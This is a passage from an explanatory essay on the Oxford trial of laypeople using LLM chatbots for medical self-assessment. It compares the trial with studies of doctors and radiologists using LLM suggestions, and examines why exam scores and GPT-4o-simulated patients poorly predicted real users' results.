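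Two users are too few to show how common this was. Bean and colleagues surveyed every participant about something slightly different, their confidence in their judgement of urgency. Confidence tended to be higher when the judgement was right (P < 0.0001), so participants had some sense of when they might be wrong, at least about where to go for care.

On average, users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group. They named fewer relevant conditions, but this doesn't show overconfidence, because the confidence question was about urgency, which the groups judged equally well. Command R+ users were less confident than the control group (P = 0.002) although they chose the right disposition about as often, so they were, if anything, underconfident.

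The survey also asked whether participants would recommend LLMs to friends or family. GPT-4o users were more willing to do so than the control group, both for medical purposes and for general use (P < 0.0001 for each). Llama 3 and Command R+ users did not differ significantly from the control group. The interface did not reveal which model was answering, so GPT-4o's reputation is unlikely to explain the result. Its users apparently liked the experience, even though they were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, who had looked things up for themselves.

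Participants also rated how much they had relied on each source of information. In random pairings of a chatbot user with a control participant, the chatbot user reported relying more on an LLM roughly 71% to 76% of the time, counting ties as half. This does not show that chatbot users trusted the suggestions, because the control participants had no chatbot to rely on.

A favourable opinion of a chatbot is weak evidence that it has helped. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) surveyed 546 people in China who had used AI to interpret their symptoms. Those who thought the AI's explanations were good also tended to feel that it helped them judge their symptoms sensibly. Both measures were self-reported, and nobody checked whether the respondents' judgements were right. The GPT-4o group in the Oxford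 study would probably have looked fairly successful in a survey like this. Ding and Wang also cite a systematic review which found that researchers have usually tested laypeople and AI systems separately, leaving little evidence on how people use an AI's recommendation to decide about care.

### Doctors who gained little from a chatbot

The best-known trial with doctors suggests that medical training is not always enough to prevent the loss of correct suggestions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4.

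The doctors proposed three diagnoses for each case, listed the evidence for and against each, and then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers prompted it. Bean and colleagues see their own result as extending this finding to the general public.

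The parallel is imperfect, because doctors with GPT-4 did no worse than doctors without it, while laypeople with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming conditions. Goh and colleagues' trial also did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They suggest that their carefully developed prompt may have drawn better answers from GPT-4 than the doctors' prompts did. If so, much of the potential benefit was lost before the doctors read GPT-4's answers. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

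Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. According to the surgical review, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. *From Tool to Teammate* responded to the 2024 result by testing a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a doctor on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with this version than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but the trial did not show that the doctor and the AI together were better than the AI alone.

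The strongest contrast with the Oxford study comes from medical students using the same model, GPT-4o. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each worked on three written cases. Those with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and also did better than GPT-4o alone. A moderate amount of medical training may therefore be enough to benefit from a chatbot. However, the cases came from a single specialty, and students know better than laypeople which details of a written case to give the chatbot.

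### Do lists of diagnoses help people who can judge them?

In a few studies, researchers gave the model the case themselves, so participants couldn't leave out details. Participants only had to decide what to do with the model's answer, which is close to the step where the Oxford figure dropped from 69% to 35%.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases, first on their own and then with output from an LLM. Their scores improved, and most of the benefit came from the list of candidate diagnoses itself. The differences between junior and senior doctors disappeared. These doctors could apparently recognise a good suggestion they had not thought of, which the Oxford participants often failed to do.

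Picking out the correct diagnosis from a list is harder than recognising that it belongs there. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, trainee radiologists diagnosed brain tumours before and after seeing an LLM's suggestions. The share of cases with the right diagnosis in their top three rose from 62.5% to 81.1%, but the share with it in first place rose only from 48.0% to 58.8%. It is unsurprising that laypeople have trouble ranking suggestions if trainee radiologists do too.

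A ranked list can also draw attention to its first item. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The list improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while the step-by-step reasoning improved it by 12.2 points.

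When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the radiologists gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was right. With the other two formats, they repeated a wrong diagnosis in only about 25% to 31%. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 80% of cases but first in only 65%, so some radiologists must have chosen another diagnosis when the correct one was listed.

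The comparison of formats is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step. That format's advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Oxford participants might plausibly also have chosen better if the chatbots had explained why one condition fitted the symptoms and another did not, though the Oxford study did not test this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly expects AI to help doctors most when it improves their access to knowledge and helps them distinguish between competing explanations, but found no study that had tested this directly.

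### Measuring how often people accept correct advice

The Oxford study did not record what participants thought before they saw the chatbot's suggestions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected initial answers from 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No comparison group reconsidered the questions without CORA, and a second look alone might have improved some answers.

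This design directly measures how often people accept correct advice. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. In the other third of these cases, the doctor did not use the correct advice on the screen, a problem that *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports. So laypeople are not the only ones who reject good advice, although the doctors' task was simpler. The doctors saw one answer to a multiple-choice question, while Oxford participants had to pick a condition out of a conversation and write it down.

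Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When doctors thought that at least one did, they accepted correct advice in 77% of the relevant cases, compared with 34% when they thought that none did. But they were also more likely to be swayed by wrong advice when they thought a source supported it. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the sources, so the doctors' opinion of a source may partly reflect how convincing they already found the answer.

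About two thirds of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were not on the doctors' lists. If participants in the Oxford study had trusted every suggestion more, they would have included more of the correct ones they left out, but also more of the wrong ones. A chatbot would therefore need to give people better reasons to choose the right suggestion over the wrong ones.

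## Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the failures

Developers can test a medical chatbot without human users by giving it exam questions or having another model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both methods on their own scenarios to see whether either would have predicted the poor results with people. The exam scores gave almost no indication of those results. The simulated patients reproduced part of the drop in diagnostic accuracy, but poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

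### The licensing exam questions

MedQA is a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that mentioned a condition on the doctors' lists, and showed the models five worked examples before each one. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates.

The researchers compared exam scores with participants' scores for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In all 30, the exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition, and in 26 it was higher than the share who chose the right disposition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

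Chatbots scored higher on exam questions than participants did in the Oxford study partly because of the format. An exam question lists the right answer among the options, so guessing earns some marks, whereas the participants had to name an illness themselves. The lack of correlation between the two sets of scores is a more serious problem, because an exam could be much easier than real use and still show which illnesses would cause trouble.

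However, the test was not well suited to finding a correlation. Pneumonia and anaemia had 40 questions each, but subarachnoid haemorrhage had only 10 and tinnitus 6. With six questions, one more right answer raises the score by 17 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of five out of six runs from about 44% to 97%. The participants' scores were uncertain too, by 10 points or more in each direction, because each was based on only about 60 responses. Random error of this size can hide a real relationship. The questions were also chosen by condition name, so one that mentions gallstones may have tested something other than recognising them. The comparison shows that a high exam score does not guarantee good results with users, but it is weaker evidence that exam scores are useless for predicting those results.

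### GPT-4o in the role of the patient

For the second test, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated patient received a scenario and the two questions, then started a conversation with one of the three chatbots and exchanged messages until the patient had answered both questions. The researchers ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

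The researchers adapted their instructions from an earlier medical study. They told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge who had to assess its own symptoms with help from an AI model. GPT-4o had to use everyday language, keep its messages reasonably short and never reveal that it was working from a written case. They also told it not to invent symptoms, "otherwise you will be penalized".

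Using GPT-4o to simulate patients removed many of the difficulties that human users create. It had the whole scenario in its input each time it wrote a message, so it had no need to remember where the pain was. It processed every reply in full and could not get bored or annoyed. Telling it that it had no medical knowledge did not remove that knowledge. On its own, GPT-4o could name a relevant condition in almost 95% of cases, so it was well placed to choose which symptoms to mention and to spot the right illness among several suggestions, both of which the participants had trouble with. Only the instruction to keep messages short was likely to make it leave things out.

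A 2026 comment in BMJ Future Health calls it unsurprising that chatbots do better with simulated patients than with real ones, since real patients leave out symptoms and add distracting details.

The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations (±5.6 points) and named a relevant condition in 60.7% (±5.5). Human participants did so in fewer than 44.2% and 34.5%, respectively. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, so more than a third of the correct diagnoses were lost in the simulated conversations. A developer who had run only this simulation would have had a substantial warning about diagnoses but none about dispositions, because 57.3% is about what the chatbots scored alone.

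The simulated patients were also far too uniform. Human participants given the same chatbot and scenario disagreed with each other more. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated runs ended with the right disposition or all ten ended with a wrong one. The average was 57.3%, so 14 to 16 combinations must have scored 100% and 10 to 12 must have scored 0%.

This uniformity makes the margin of ±5.6 points too narrow for generalising to other illnesses. The calculation treats the 300 conversations as independent, but a tenth run that ends like the previous nine adds very little information. Counting each combination only once makes the margin about three times as wide.

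### How closely simulated scores followed human scores

For each chatbot, the researchers plotted the participants' score against the simulated patients' score in each of the ten scenarios, then fitted a straight line. The slope shows how much the participants' score rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that the two scores rise by the same amount, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated patients' score does not help predict the participants' score.

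| Chatbot | Slope for dispositions | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

With GPT-4o, if simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, participants scored about 3.3 points higher. Assuming the ± figures are 95% intervals, the true difference could be from about 0.8 to 5.8 points. The interval for Llama 3 reaches zero and the one for Command R+ extends well below it, so only the GPT-4o result is reasonably clear evidence of a relationship.

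Bean and colleagues report no relationship for conditions. None of the three slopes differs clearly from zero, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The interval for Command R+ includes slopes of up to 0.5.

The slopes for dispositions are low partly because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%. Suppose participants scored between 30% and 60% on every scenario, while simulated patients always failed the harder ones and always solved the easier ones. The simulation would have separated the harder scenarios from the easier ones perfectly, yet the slope could not exceed 0.3. Bean and colleagues call the simulated scores "only weakly predictive", which is fair given the uncertainty. But a slope of 0.33 implies that GPT-4o's users did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios the simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong.

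### Simulated patients are too alike

Other researchers have found the same lack of variation. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models playing psychiatric patients with eight samples of real people who filled in symptom questionnaires. Among respondents with the same total score, the models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people's. Real people tend to have only some symptoms of a disorder, but on questionnaires for depression and anxiety, high-scoring models reported practically every symptom in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for people with the same totals.

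The paper's explanation also fits the Oxford result. Simulated patients differ only because their instructions differ or the software picks words at random. In the Oxford simulation, all ten patients for a scenario had the same instructions, whereas the human participants differed in education, habits and experience with chatbots. More varied instructions help, since half to two thirds of the natural variation returned when models had a real person's symptom profile to put into words.

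The same paper has evidence about people who pretend to be ill, as the Oxford participants did. In an earlier experiment, 39 healthy students had pretended to be injured to get a reduction in tuition fees. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, they answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For the LLMs, the ratio was at most 0.37. Healthy people may therefore be better stand-ins for patients than LLMs, though filling in a questionnaire is much simpler than holding a conversation.

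### Simulated users are too cooperative

The largest direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then 31 LLMs played the same customers with the same AI agent. The LLMs gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that makes the agent look more successful than it is with people.

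They also scored how closely each LLM resembled the human customers, from 0 to 100, by combining behaviour, success rates and satisfaction ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best LLM scored 76.0, and GPT-4o, the model that played the Oxford patients, scored 71.2. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and four models trained to imitate people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

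As a simulated user, GPT-4o had a communication style especially unlike a person's, scoring 31.5 compared with 87.4 for people. Yet the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its success rate with people by only 9.6 points on average, slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. A simulated user can evidently write very differently from a person and still produce roughly the right success rate. In the Oxford study, however, the simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than people did.

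The results also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) uses retail tasks from the same benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. Replacing one version of Claude with another as the customer changed the agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play every patient to make the comparison between the three chatbots fair, but the scores of 57.3% and 60.7% might have been quite different with another model as the patient.

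### Vague, forgetful and dishonest patients

Medical researchers have since built more difficult simulated patients. The simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) has instructions to be vague about the location, character, duration and onset of symptoms, and about what makes them better or worse. Of these details, location was missing from the gallstones message and onset from the first headache message. Clinicians found the simulator's patients more realistic than those of the simulator it was based on.

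*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models as doctors on 300 cases. Each simulated patient had two communication problems from six types, including poor memory, limited health literacy, anxiety and reluctance to admit something embarrassing. A forgetful patient might say that the pain started "maybe last week" when the record gives a specific day. A second step checked each message against the medical record so that these problems would not accidentally change the patient's illness. The communication problems reduced diagnostic accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points and made conversations 34% to 55% longer.

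The size of that drop depends on how difficult the researchers chose to make the patients. A single communication problem reduced accuracy by 9.7 points. Predicting results with the public would require knowing how common and severe each problem is among real users.

Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested different kinds of patient behaviour separately in *MedDialBench*. They ran 85 cases with five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 17 versions of each patient, for a total of 7,225 conversations. Patients who invented symptoms lowered accuracy the most, by 18.8 to 30.6 points. Patients who withheld facts lowered it by about 6 to 14 points, and vague or incoherent patients made no significant difference. Models that asked more questions recovered more of the withheld facts, but asking questions did not help when patients invented symptoms.

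Withholding did little harm here, although omissions were a problem in the Oxford conversations. This may be because Luo and colleagues let the models question a patient for up to 20 turns, and the patient always replied, while an Oxford participant could stop after one message. Luo and colleagues also dropped 22 cases that none of the models could diagnose with a cooperative patient.

### Patients modelled on real conversations

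Designers can also base simulated patients' behaviour on records of real conversations. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and chatbots and built a simulator that controls the medical facts separately from the patient's emotions, strategy and style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then tested how well four LLMs judged urgency in 1,164 cases with five types of patient, and found that communication style could significantly change the LLMs' judgments.

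This simulator is probably much closer to the Oxford participants than GPT-4o was with its short prompt. But graders' inability to tell simulated messages from real ones does not show that simulated patients leave out the same facts as real patients with the same illness, or make the same decisions afterwards.

Matos, Mansouri, Luo and their colleagues all measured the LLM's own judgement of the case. None of their tests covers the second loss in the Oxford study, which occurred between the chatbot's suggestions and the participant's final answer. To reproduce that loss, a simulated patient would have to overlook conditions named in long replies and choose wrong suggestions about as often as people do. Researchers can only measure how often people make these mistakes by observing them.

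Developers also train chatbots with simulated patients, which may make the simulations less useful for testing. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated users whose first message reveals little, some or all of the relevant information, with probabilities informed by the conversations Paruchuri and colleagues studied. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), some patients play down an emergency and resist advice to go to hospital, and the simulator checks its draft replies for being too cooperative. Such training could make chatbots better at asking questions, but a chatbot trained on one type of simulated patient may do better with similar ones in a test than with the public.

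### When simulation is enough

Simulation lets researchers present the same patient to every model, change one detail at a time, and repeat the whole test whenever a developer updates the chatbot. They can also include emergencies without putting anyone at risk. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes such tests for health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, with thousands of turns of conversation. But the tests can have faults. In early rounds for the Kenyan chatbot, all simulated users wrote from a single WhatsApp contact, so the context from each patient carried over to the next.

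*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) concludes that simulated users are believable enough to suggest possible problems, but not accurate enough to estimate how large an effect would be among real people. The same distinction makes sense in medicine. A chatbot that recommends a dark room to a simulated patient who plausibly describes a sudden headache has a fault worth fixing, but good advice to a thousand simulated patients doesn't show that real people would get good advice too.

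Bean and colleagues want developers, policymakers and regulators to use tests with people as the basis for judging how chatbots deal with users before any deployment in healthcare. The University of Oxford compares such testing to clinical trials for new medicines. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which is about chatbots in general, adds that simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups, so developers might miss the difficulties those groups have.

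Testing with people need not be very expensive. The Oxford researchers paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900, and collected their responses in under eight weeks. That excludes recruitment fees, payments to the participants they had to replace, and the researchers' and doctors' time, but doctors would have to write and check the scenarios for a simulation too. Google's symptom-checking experiment shows that a company with a popular app can recruit many more people. Judging the results can be laborious, though, and Breda and colleagues needed more than 250 hours of clinicians' work to evaluate 517 of their conversations.

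A better argument for simulation is that it is faster than testing with people. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o by the time the Oxford study appeared. A developer who releases several models a year could use simulations throughout development and test with people before each major release. The developer could then compare the two sets of results to judge how far to trust the simulations.

Researchers could already run a first check of this kind with the Oxford data. Llama 3 is still available because its weights are open, so they could have a newer simulator talk to it about the same ten scenarios. They could then compare what simulated and human users left out, which conditions Llama 3 mentioned to them, and their final answers. A simulator that matched people on all three would be a much better substitute than the one Bean and colleagues tested, provided its designers had not used the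 same conversations to build it.
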